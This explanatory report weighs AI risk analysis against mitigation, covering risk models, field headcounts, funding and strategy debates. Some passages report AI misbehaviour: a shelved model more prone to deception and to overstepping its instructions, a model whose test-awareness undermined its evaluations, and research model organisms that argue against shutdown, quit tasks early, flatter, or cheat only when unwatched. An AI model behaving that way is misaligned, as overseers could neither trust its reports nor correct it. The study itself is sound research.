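# Dividing effort between analysing AI risk and reducing it

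## Risk analysis and risk mitigation: the two kinds of work

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm in many ways, and people who want to prevent that harm have to choose what to work on. Suppose a funder can pay ten researchers for a year. She could have them build a safeguard, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from helping users break into computer networks. Or she could have them find out which danger most needs a safeguard: network break-ins, help with biological weapons, AI systems that ignore their developers' instructions, or a danger nobody has identified yet. The filter will do little good if break-ins turn out to be a small problem. But a year spent studying the dangers doesn't make anyone safer by itself, and someone still has to pay for a safeguard afterwards.

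Risk analysis is the work of finding out what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it is, and what would change that. Risk mitigation is the work of reducing the risk. An analyst might write a threat model (an account of who could misuse a system and by what steps), run an "uplift study" to measure how much an AI model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities, or estimate the yearly cost of AI-assisted crime. People doing mitigation might remove weapons-related material from a model's training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or vet customers before giving them access. Writing and enforcing a law that requires such vetting is also mitigation.

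Risk managers in older industries use some of these words more narrowly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standards and divides risk management into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. "Risk analysis" there is only the third stage, where people work out likelihood and consequences, and "risk evaluation" means deciding whether the result is acceptable. AI researchers mostly use "evaluation" to mean a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The two groups' uses of "mitigation" are closer. The paper counts only measures that make harm less likely or less severe, which leaves out insuring against a risk or simply accepting it.

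### The steps of a risk analysis

An analysis starts with a list of hazards, or sources of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed survey of the research, describes several ways to compile one, including threat modelling, forecasting, and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. An empty list is weak evidence that a system is safe, because teams who attack a system to find its weaknesses often miss them, particularly when they have little time or access.

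A hazard does no damage by itself, so the analyst next traces the path from hazard to harm. A model that can write malicious code is a hazard. For harm to follow, someone has to want to use it, get access to it, pick a victim, get past the victim's defences and do something damaging once inside. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, complain that most published estimates of AI risk cover only the start of this path, by scoring what the model can do. Such a score is an input to a risk model, which should output an amount of harm and its likelihood.

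Then come the numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each they estimated four quantities, once for attackers who make little or no use of AI and again for attackers who do use it:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

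In an invented example, a hundred criminal groups each launch 20 attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. AI then lets each group launch 40 attacks a year and raises the success rate to 6%, increasing the expected damage to $48 million a year.

The analyst can use a model like this to compare options. A safeguard that brought the success rate back to 5% would save $8 million a year, while one that brought attacks back down to 20 per group would save $24 million. If the two cost about the same, the funder's ten researchers should work on reducing the volume of attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that mitigation can concentrate on a bottleneck, where one capability opens up a whole path to harm.

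The analyst can also compare the result with a fixed limit. The same paper gives the example of the US aviation regulator, which requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies' safety frameworks typically contain no numerical limit on risk. Instead, the company says it will add particular protections if a model has particular capabilities. Murray and colleagues object in the cyberattack study that this approach never measures the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much the protections reduce it or whether they are enough.

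Finally, analysts have to state how uncertain their estimates are. For one of the nine kinds of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with a range around each number, in two rounds with a discussion in between. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew values repeatedly from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. To get estimates at larger scale, the researchers had language models play experts and asked a human expert to catch implausible answers. In seven of the nine cases, the expected damage was higher with the AI systems of the time than without them. But the human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet.

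That is a serious limit, as the invented example shows. If AI raises the attacks per group only from 20 to 22, the safeguard against successful attacks saves $4.4 million and the safeguard against volume saves $2.4 million, which reverses their ranking. The advice to the funder therefore depends on the kind of number that experts find hardest to agree on. The researchers reply that published figures let experts pinpoint where they disagree. That seems a fair defence here, because anybody who doubts the plan knows which number to check.

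### Where mitigation acts

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer a simpler formula for thinking about what can lower a risk:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard is how severe and how common the source of danger is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so the formula is a list of places to intervene and, unlike the cyberattack model, isn't meant to be filled in with numbers.

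If an AI model is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, training it to refuse such requests reduces the hazard. OpenAI describes refusals as one layer of its protection against cyber abuse, along with automatic classifiers and later detection of misuse that got through. Keeping the model away from most users reduces exposure. Google, for example, withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the public in September 2026, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic also limited exposure temporarily by delaying a release six weeks to give researchers time to develop new protections, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Repairing the software that the model might attack reduces vulnerability without changing the model.

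Suppose an analyst discovers that most of the damage would fall on hospitals with old software. Her finding doesn't change any of the three terms, but it gives the funder a reason to pay for repairing that software before paying for work on getting models to refuse harmful requests.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version, which divides the whole product by the ability to cope with or recover from an accident. They add it for the extreme case in which people lose control of a very powerful AI system. That ability might then be zero, and there would be no recovery to learn from. An analyst of that risk cannot wait for a record of past accidents, as an analyst of car crashes can.

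### Work that is both

The definitions sort most work easily, but evaluations are harder to classify. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task. The scores were knowledge and protected nobody by themselves, but they were the reason OpenAI made the decision that did protect people.

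Some companies make testing one of their safeguards. OpenAI's safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" next to encryption and stricter isolation. Even an inconclusive result can lead a company to tighten its safeguards. In August 2026, solely because it could not rule out that its coming Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, OpenAI expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

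When developers use a test to decide whether to proceed with a model, an unreliable test also fails as a safeguard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes how the testing organisation Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model commented on the test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of alignment.

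A stranger case is the model organism, an AI model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five made from a small open model, each with one fault that appears only when its instructions suggest that nobody is watching closely. One argues against shutting down AI systems, and another stops after the first 25–60% of a list of tasks. Each is paired with a model trained on the same requests but with well-behaved answers, so researchers can check whether a detection method picks up the fault or merely the extra training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used faulty models, some that flatter and others that cheat at their assigned tasks, to test a training method, and found that it can make such faults worse.

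Building model organisms takes the same engineering skills as making models safer, but it produces a less safe model. It counts as analysis by the definition because its purpose is to learn something. How much researchers learn from it is open to doubt. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that some results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe.

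Published lists differ on which work counts as analysis and which as mitigation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts risk thresholds under analysis and the "if-then commitments" they trigger under mitigation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts evaluations under risk assessment but verification (checking that a system meets its specification) under development. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat research on monitoring as a way to reduce exposure, although the direct result of monitoring is knowledge that a hazard exists.

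Any figure for the split between analysis and mitigation depends on how the person counting classifies borderline work such as evaluations and model organisms. A group of ten might have two people estimating risks, three running evaluations, one building model organisms and four building safeguards. An honest count could put analysis at 20% of the effort if it includes only the risk estimates, or at 60% if it also includes the evaluations and model organisms.

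### Three questions that people confuse

How effort is divided today is a factual question. Answering it requires counting the people and money devoted to each kind of work, and stating a rule for classifying work that does both.

Whether analysis gets too small a share of effort is a judgement that depends on how much its findings would improve decisions, not on the size of the share alone. The answer probably differs between dangers. On AI-made images of child sexual abuse, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judges the science comparatively mature and says that progress is held back by problems with standardisation and adoption, and by safeguards that users can easily remove. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. More analysts would do little there. On biological weapons, it asks for uplift studies and practical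 thresholds because several developers' tests can no longer rule out a high risk of misuse, and more analysts might help a good deal with that work.

A separate question is who should do the analysis. A company knows its own models best but has a financial stake in the result. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to scrap its model but objects to a private company making such decisions. Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Governments can also share the work, as they do on climate change through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and a funder can commission a study that no single researcher would have time for. An individual researcher cannot redo the whole analysis before choosing a job, and she has little reason to try if somebody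 has already published a good one. She can choose to work on the filter even if she believes the field needs far more analysis.

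## Who works on AI risk, and on what

Nobody keeps a register of the people who work on AI risk, so McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, went through organisations one at a time and estimated a total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full-time for a year, or part-time work adding up to that. About 600 FTEs are technical work, meaning research on AI systems themselves, and about 500 are non-technical work such as policy research, regulation and advocacy. McAleese's 2022 estimate was 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

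McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and then made "an intuitive guess". Readers caught some errors. One noticed that Apart Research was listed twice, with 10 people and with 40, and McAleese replaced the two entries with one of 30. The corrected list has 629 technical FTEs at 70 organisations, or 604 at the 67 that were still open in 2025. The non-technical list adds up to 489 FTEs at 45 organisations, slightly below the round 500 in his summary.

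McAleese gave each organisation one label for its kind of work. Among the technical organisations still open, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) has 122 people, evaluations have 100, and the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, has 82. The largest technical group, with 190, is a mixed category that includes Google DeepMind's safety researchers and several training programmes. On the non-technical list, organisations labelled "governance" have 223 people, those labelled "research" have 161, advocacy groups have 79 and forecasters have 20.

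Putting all of an organisation's staff under one label can hide some of their work. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's technical people count as interpretability researchers, although the company also tests its models for dangerous abilities.

McAleese's fitted curves show technical FTEs growing 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, and technical organisations 24%. He gives about 30% a year for both non-technical FTEs and non-technical organisations. These rates are shaky because he assumed that every organisation had its present staff from the day it opened. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research anywhere, against roughly 50 on McAleese's curve, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Inflated early numbers make growth look slower than it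 was. On the other hand, the doubling of technical FTEs since 2022, or 26% a year, comes partly from a longer list of organisations.

Another reader guessed that the number of people making AI more capable is growing 30–40% a year. If so, safety researchers are a shrinking fraction of all AI researchers, even though their number is rising quickly.

### Who is missing from the count

The largest gap is probably inside the AI companies. McAleese lists 85 technical FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, plus 20 governance staff at the last two, for a total of 105. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that 373 of more than 11,000 people at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4%, worked on safety, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and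 only two or three at xAI.

Olson meant her figure to sound small, but it is three and a half times McAleese's. For OpenAI alone, her figure is 200 people and his is 25. The two were probably counting different jobs. McAleese included only teams that work full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, and he acknowledged that this leaves out employees who do safety work some of the time. Olson's method isn't public. As Mentat points out, "safety" could cover alignment research, attacks on models to find their flaws, policy work, or the handling of abusive users. A company could therefore double its safety headcount by reclassifying a department.

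Universities are hard to count for a different reason. Many academics who work on AI safety don't belong to an organisation with "safety" in its name or mission, so a search for such organisations misses them. A 2026 survey of conference papers looked for a known safety organisation or funder behind each of 954 safety papers from that year, and found one for only 150. It used a fixed list of names and, by its own estimate, missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Even with those added, the survey suggests that most published safety research now comes from people outside the organisations that specialise in it.

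Even for the groups on McAleese's list, the staff counts can be far off. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, said it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 McAleese listed. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, said its count of 25 FTEs was too high because perhaps only a quarter of its work concerns the risks of advanced AI. The list includes the British, American and EU government bodies but not the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, and one reader found many Chinese research groups missing.

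The estimates seem to be mostly too low. One reader compared the 2022 and 2025 versions and saw that McAleese had revised nearly every past year upwards, apparently because he kept discovering people who had been in the field for years. The reader calculated that if the pattern holds, the true number for 2025 is 50–100% higher than the estimate, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that his change of method explains part of the revision, so the correction is likely to be smaller.

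There is no full count for 2026, and a review of the field's hiring needs found no reliable one that spring. It estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety fellowships during the year, about twice McAleese's figure for the entire field. Not all of them will stay, and some attend more than one programme. But fellowships mostly train technical researchers, so the technical side has probably grown a good deal since September 2025.

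### How the mix of work has changed

A headcount from one year can't show whether analysis has lost ground. The longest record of that trend is a dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, from 2005 to June 2026. Its compiler collected foundings, publications, grants and laws, with a source for each, and sorted them into categories. "Foundations and strategy" fell from 67% of events in 2005 to 2013 to 6% from 2024 onwards, while technical safety rose to about 60%.

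Strategy work's share of events fell from 67% to 6% because everything else grew far more. The compiler found only nine events for the whole of the first period, so 67% is six events. The latest period has 82, excluding grants, and 6% of 82 is about five. Six events in nine years became five in two and a half years, so if anything strategy work sped up.

Even this comparison is weak, because it covers only the events that the compiler collected. The compiler used current sources to go through recent years in detail but relied on retrospectives for the early ones, so a workshop or minor paper from 2008 was much less likely to be included than its equivalent from 2025.

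The label "Foundations and strategy" is also a poor match for risk analysis. It covers forecasting and research on humanity's long-term prospects, but also agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised decision-maker would reason. A theorem of that kind doesn't show how likely an accident is or which safeguard to buy. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where agent foundations began, decided to leave technical research for communications and policy.

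The compiler put evaluations under technical safety. The latest period had 12 of these events, and counting them as analysis would raise its share from 6% to about 21%. Arguably, then, analysis changed its form. Philosophers first wrote about what superhuman machines might do, and engineers later began testing capable machines once they existed.

The same survey of conference papers gives a more systematic but narrower picture. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts, and 2,328 were classed as AI safety. Their share of all papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, the third conference, which was still to come that year.

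| Topic | Safety papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Resistance to adversarial inputs | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find flaws) | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 |

Eight papers out of 2,328 is about a third of one percent. That is not a reliable measure of the share of effort, because people who write about strategy mostly publish reports and essays and have little reason to send their work to a machine-learning conference. The figure for dangerous capabilities is a better guide. Testing a model for them is technical work that these conferences could well publish, yet it makes up only 2.4% of the safety papers. This may be partly because companies and government institutes do much of the testing and publish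 the results in their own reports.

The best estimate of how many people do strategy work comes from *Macrostrategy research*, a guide by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Macrostrategy is research on the largest strategic questions about humanity's long-term future, today mostly about advanced AI. A macrostrategy researcher might sketch what would happen if AI systems began to improve themselves very quickly, or look for serious problems that nobody is working on yet. 80,000 Hours thinks "probably only dozens" of people do this full time with a focus on AI.

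80,000 Hours recommends macrostrategy as a career in its guide, so it has some reason to stress how few people do it. But the estimate fits McAleese's table, which lists eight FTEs at Forethought. The guide calls Forethought the clearest example of an organisation devoted to AI macrostrategy. Two Oxford institutes that did much of the earlier work, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, have closed. 80,000 Hours also says that the remaining teams are tiny and turn most applicants away. If that is right, more applicants would not enlarge the field by much, and a funder who wanted more macrostrategy would have to pay for new posts.

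### Who pays for it

Alongside the 323 events, the compiler recorded 79 grants for AI safety, worth about $764 million. Funders gave almost nothing before 2014, then about $128 million from 2014 to 2019, $59 million in 2020 and 2021, $242 million in 2022 and 2023, and $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026.

For most of that history the money came from philanthropists, above all the foundation Open Philanthropy. Governments became major funders in 2023, when Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The compiler attributes $159 million to that institute and about $339 million, or 44% of the total, to all governments together. Some of the government entries are budgets announced for several years ahead, such as Canada's $36.5 million, which covers five years.

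The compiler concluded from these figures that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. If it did, philanthropy has since retaken the lead. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for the field. The 2025 figure alone is more than the compiler recorded for all governments in all years. It is also more than the $335 million recorded for all funders since 2024, so the grant list must be missing a great deal of recent money. Coefficient Giving changed its name to reflect a move from one main donor towards many. It says that donors other than its original backer, Good Ventures, supplied over $200 million of its giving across all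 causes in 2025.

In 2026 the foundation was on course to commit over $1 billion under the same three headings. It committed $352 million in August, about as much as in all of 2025.

OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, may become as large a funder. OpenAI wrote, in its answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), that the foundation had initially committed $25 billion to health, including cures for disease, and to technical work on "AI resilience". In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. OpenAI calls resilience a core focus but doesn't say how much of the money will go to it. The UK AI Security Institute is much smaller, with a budget that the compiler puts at about £50 million a year.

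None of these totals separates analysis from mitigation. Coefficient Giving's three headings don't match the distinction, so a grant for technical safety might pay for a new training method or for a study of how often models deceive their users. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience work includes "independent testing and evaluations", which would count as analysis on a broad definition, but it also includes safety research and industry standards. The UK institute is mainly known for its evaluations, and 50 of the 75 people McAleese counts there have that label. But it also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended.

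The grant list has $96.7 million, or 13% of the total, under evaluations, nearly all of it from 2024 and 2025. Most of this is money for the Canadian, Australian and EU bodies, which the compiler counted entirely as evaluations. The compiler put most of the much larger British sum under fieldbuilding. Counting the money for all four as evaluations would raise the evaluations share to about 33%, while counting it all as fieldbuilding would lower that share to about 4%.

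To get a better figure, a funder would have to classify the grants one by one, and few people have time to do that. A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide award AI safety grants for a living. A current grantmaker there says that when the foundation isn't funding some kind of work, it's probably because nobody there has had time to think about it. Analysis of which research to fund may therefore be in short supply too.

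### How much of the work is analysis

Effort can be roughly measured in people instead of money. McAleese's tables give 604 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs at organisations still open, a total of 1,093.

Under a narrow definition, analysis means macrostrategy and forecasting. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and forecasts its progress, has 25 FTEs across the two tables. Forethought has 8, and the AI Futures Project, ACS Research and the Center on Long-Term Risk have 5 each. AI Impacts, known for its surveys of researchers' forecasts, adds 3, for a total of 51. This total excludes bigger organisations, such as Redwood Research, for which 80,000 Hours considers macrostrategy a side activity.

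A middle definition adds research on which laws, standards or agreements would reduce the risk, known as governance research. The non-technical table lists 161 people at organisations labelled "research". Of these, 16 already fall under the narrow definition, so the middle definition adds 145. A broad definition adds another 100 people, who work at the three organisations labelled "evals": the UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19).

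| Definition of analysis | Calculation | People | Share of 1,093 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: macrostrategy and forecasting | 25 + 8 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 3 | 51 | 4.7% |
| Middle: adding governance research | 51 + 145 | 196 | 17.9% |
| Broad: adding evaluations | 196 + 100 | 296 | 27.1% |

The broad figure is almost six times the narrow one, and not a single person has changed jobs.

Smaller classification choices also change the shares. McAleese labels the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the best-known research groups on the subject, "governance", the same label he gives regulators. Counting its 40 people as researchers raises the middle share to 22% and the broad share to 31%. He labels Open Philanthropy's 15 people "research", although their main business is giving away money. Interpretability arguably belongs under analysis too, since it immediately produces knowledge about models.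 Adding its 122 people to the 296 would bring the share to 38%. But many of them hope to use what they learn to correct models, and few are trying to find out how large a risk is.

The uncertainty about company staff has an even larger effect. If Olson's count of 373 is right, McAleese's 105 is too low by 268, and the field has 1,361 people. The broad share would then fall from 27% to 22% if all 268 build safeguards, or rise to 41% if they all run evaluations. The true share is presumably somewhere between, but there is no way to tell where from either count.

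The narrow share drops only slightly, to 3.7% in both cases, and it would stay below 10% even if there were twice as many strategists and forecasters as McAleese's table suggests. A funder can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one in ten people working on AI risk are asking which dangers matter most. To also count the people who test models, she would first have to ask the companies what their safety staff do.

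## The 2019 proposal to put strategy research first

In 2019 Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argued that far more people should be asking which dangers matter most and what to do about them. Their subject was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, and they treated AI as one of several sources. They wrote for effective altruists, a community that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. The essay also explained why Convergence, a new organisation for this kind of research, should exist, so the three had a stake in the answer. They still discussed at length the reasons they might be wrong.

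### Values, strategy and tactics

The proposal sorts research by how directly it guides action. Values research, which is roughly ethics, is about what to aim for. Strategy research is the search for the best plan to achieve a broad aim, such as minimising existential risk. Tactics research is about how to carry out one part of that plan. If strategists conclude, for example, that countries need to compete less fiercely to build human-level AI, tactics researchers can ask how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments.

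Two other kinds of work support all three levels. Informing research gathers facts about the world, and improvement research makes other research better, for example by borrowing methods from economics or computer science. Rozendal and colleagues count both as strategy research when they serve a strategic question. By that definition, a study of how much AI helps people make biological weapons is strategy research if a funder commissions it to decide which dangers to focus on, but it serves tactics if a company runs it to adjust a filter.

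Rozendal and colleagues argue that strategy should come first because people working on existential risk don't yet know the basics. With "strategic clarity", those people would know who the important actors are, what those actors can do, what the consequences would be, and which plans deserve priority, and they would be confident that they hadn't overlooked anything important. The paper quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which says that "for many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign", meaning that we don't know whether more of something helps or hurts. Faster economic growth, for instance, might fund more safety research or bring dangerous AI sooner.

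The 2019 proposal is that the total value of research at each level follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then fast, then slowly again. Progress is slow at first partly because the level above is unsettled. A strategist who is unsure of her values, for example, will probably study questions that turn out not to matter. Somebody also has to untangle the problems and define the terms. Then each good piece of work raises several more good questions, and growth is exponential for a while. Eventually researchers have solved the big questions or found them intractable. By then the level below has got through its own slow start, so the next researcher does more good there. The proposal therefore doesn't call for everyone to do strategy until it is finished.

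The rule of thumb is to work at the highest level where new information would still make a large difference. For existential risk in 2019, that level was strategy, according to the proposal. It would still have kept some moral philosophers and some people working on tactics, the latter partly because trying out tactics can clear up strategic questions.

The S-curve is a conjecture, and it would be hard to test. Rozendal and colleagues admit that it is difficult to trace consequences back to a research project even after it has ended, so nobody can plot the value of strategy research against time. The history of the field is also ambiguous under this model. Strategy's share of AI safety work has shrunk, which the model would predict if researchers had settled the large questions and moved on. But the share would also have shrunk if they had rushed into tactics with those questions still open.

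### What commenters objected to

The most detailed objection came from a commenter who agreed that the uncertainty was large but doubted that more strategy research would reduce it. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had already put resources into strategy. If extra work were so valuable, he said, he should have been able to name more useful results from the previous five years. He credited strategists with some, such as the insight that human activity poses a much larger existential risk than natural disasters do. But he thought the remaining questions either were intractable or required close knowledge of a particular setting, such as one organisation.

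He therefore expected little from outside researchers sitting at their desks and considering how to divide resources between risks. He thought people reduce strategic uncertainty mostly the way executives do when they debate their company's plans in a meeting, and he was reluctant to call that research. He was much keener on work that helps a specific funder with its next decision.

He also thought some useful factual research would be easy to do. His examples included gathering fuller data on the inputs and outputs of AI development, compiling a list of AI milestones for forecasters, and interviewing US officials about how they understand AI. He thought he could list 10 to 100 such projects that he would pay significant sums to see done.

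Rozendal and colleagues replied that they didn't believe in strategy research without facts or tactics either, but that a modest amount of fact-gathering would support a lot of useful strategy, and that deciding which facts to gather is a strategic question. They added that good company strategies draw on research by staff and consultants, and that the meetings raise questions someone has to answer afterwards. They also said that companies can judge a strategy by its profits, while people reducing existential risk have no measure so clear. This last remark probably supports the commenter more than them, since researchers without such a measure can go wrong for years without noticing.

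Rozendal and colleagues also disagreed with the commenter about how safely one can learn by acting. They had warned that a clumsy approach to the wrong policymakers could make governments less likely to take existential risk seriously, whereas general research leaves time to correct mistakes. The commenter pointed out that people can interview officials, or take a job in government, without pushing any policy. Rozendal and colleagues accepted this and said that the danger lies in trying to change things, not in observing them from the inside.

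The commenter ended by challenging strategists to prove him wrong by producing valuable results within a few years. In one follow-up, Convergence Analysis collected "crucial questions for longtermists" (people who give great weight to the long-term future) and described the collection as a kind of research agenda. A list of questions hardly meets the challenge, but one small organisation's output is a poor test of the whole approach.

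### What information is worth

The disagreement is easier to judge with a measure of what analysis achieves, such as the value of information. This is how much better a decision is expected to turn out because somebody learned something before making it. Information has no value in this sense if the decision would have been the same without it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% risk of a catastrophe. It would come from either source A or source B, and a funder thinks the two are equally likely. Spending her whole budget on the right source would reduce the risk by 4 percentage points, and money spent on the wrong source would do nothing. She can start work immediately or first pay for a study to find out which source it is.

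If returns are linear, so that each dollar spent on the right source does as much good as the one before, she removes 2.0 points on average without a study, however she divides the money. With a study that takes 10% of the budget and identifies the right source 70% of the time, she removes an average of 0.9 × 0.7 × 4 = 2.52 points. A more thorough study that takes 30% of the budget and is right 80% of the time gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.24 points, which is better than no study but worse than the smaller one.

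Now suppose that the first dollars do the most good, so the risk removed grows with the square root of the money spent on the real source. Without a study, her best plan is to put half on each source, which removes 4 × √0.5 = 2.83 points whichever source is real. After the cheaper study, she should put about 76% of the original budget on the named source and 14% on the other, in case the study is wrong.

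| Share of budget spent on analysis | Accuracy | Points removed, linear returns | Points removed, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 10% | 70% | 2.52 | 2.89 |
| 30% | 80% | 2.24 | 2.76 |

The cheaper study adds 0.52 points with linear returns. With square-root returns it adds only 0.06, and the thorough study does net harm. Analysis is worthwhile when it redirects effort, and the funder had less to redirect because she had already hedged by spreading her money sensibly. That hedge had protected her against most of the loss from not knowing.

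What she believed beforehand also matters. If she was already 90% sure that the source was A, and a 70%-accurate study pointed to B, A would still be more likely, at about 79%. With linear returns, she would fund work on A whatever the study found, so she would have wasted a tenth of her budget on the study.

Bostrom's remark about signs describes a case where analysis is worth much more. Suppose money spent on the wrong source adds as much risk as money spent on the right one removes. An even split then achieves nothing, because the two effects cancel out. With linear returns, the cheaper study lets her remove 1.44 points, when she could otherwise expect to remove none. The case for strategy research is therefore stronger for interventions that might backfire, such as lobbying for a new law, than for repairing hospital software, which is unlikely to make anyone less safe.

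People working on AI risk already spread their effort over many dangers, so the hedged figures are probably the better guide for much of their work. No formal model appears to settle how to divide the real budget. The economic models of 2026 mostly concern a different choice, between making AI safer and making it more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a company's computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers, starting from shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. Safety research in this model lowers the danger directly, so it counts as mitigation. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which Gan calls the closest to his own, companies choose between speed and safety.

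A few of these models include learning. Gan mentions one by Koh and Sanguanmoo in which a speed limit adapts as a company learns by doing and by waiting, but nobody in that model pays analysts. Gan also asks how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. Among the simple rules he tested, the loss is small unless safety work also makes AI more capable. This value-of-information result counts against the value of analysis. However, his regulator faces only one danger, the loss of human control over AI, so it never has to decide which danger to work on.

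### Which work to do first

The funder could also do analysis now and mitigation later, which is roughly what Ord recommended in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He argued that people see distant threats poorly, so someone who spends a decade on a particular approach to AI safety may discover that she chose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

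Other work benefits from an early start. Ord lists setting a better course, improving one's own skills, and recruiting people or raising money. He thought that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later, and that labour used for growth or for finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much as usual. These multiples are guesses that he calls plausible but didn't derive. Research that must go through a long series of stages may also need to start early.

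He recommended this emphasis for "the next decade", which ended in 2024. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. On his own timetable, the balance should already have moved towards work on specific risks. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises against settling on any one date and asks what a portfolio of work should look like when nobody knows how soon AI will transform the world.

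Even in 2015 there was a reason not to wait. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that if powerful AI arrives early, only the people working now can prepare for it, whereas many others will have time to prepare for a late arrival. He compared work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at its arriving 20 to 70 years out. He assumed that an extra unit of work does less good the more work a problem receives in total, in inverse proportion:

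value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = relative probability × relative usefulness of work done today × how many times more work the later problem will receive

The median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, although the researchers thought that scenario much less likely. Under a second model, in which work done today attracts more work in future, work on the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable.

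The individual estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest ones in the first model gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion, and that the estimates might be easy to improve because people had given most of them little thought. The illustration supports analysis like improving these estimates, because it takes little effort and could change the decision.

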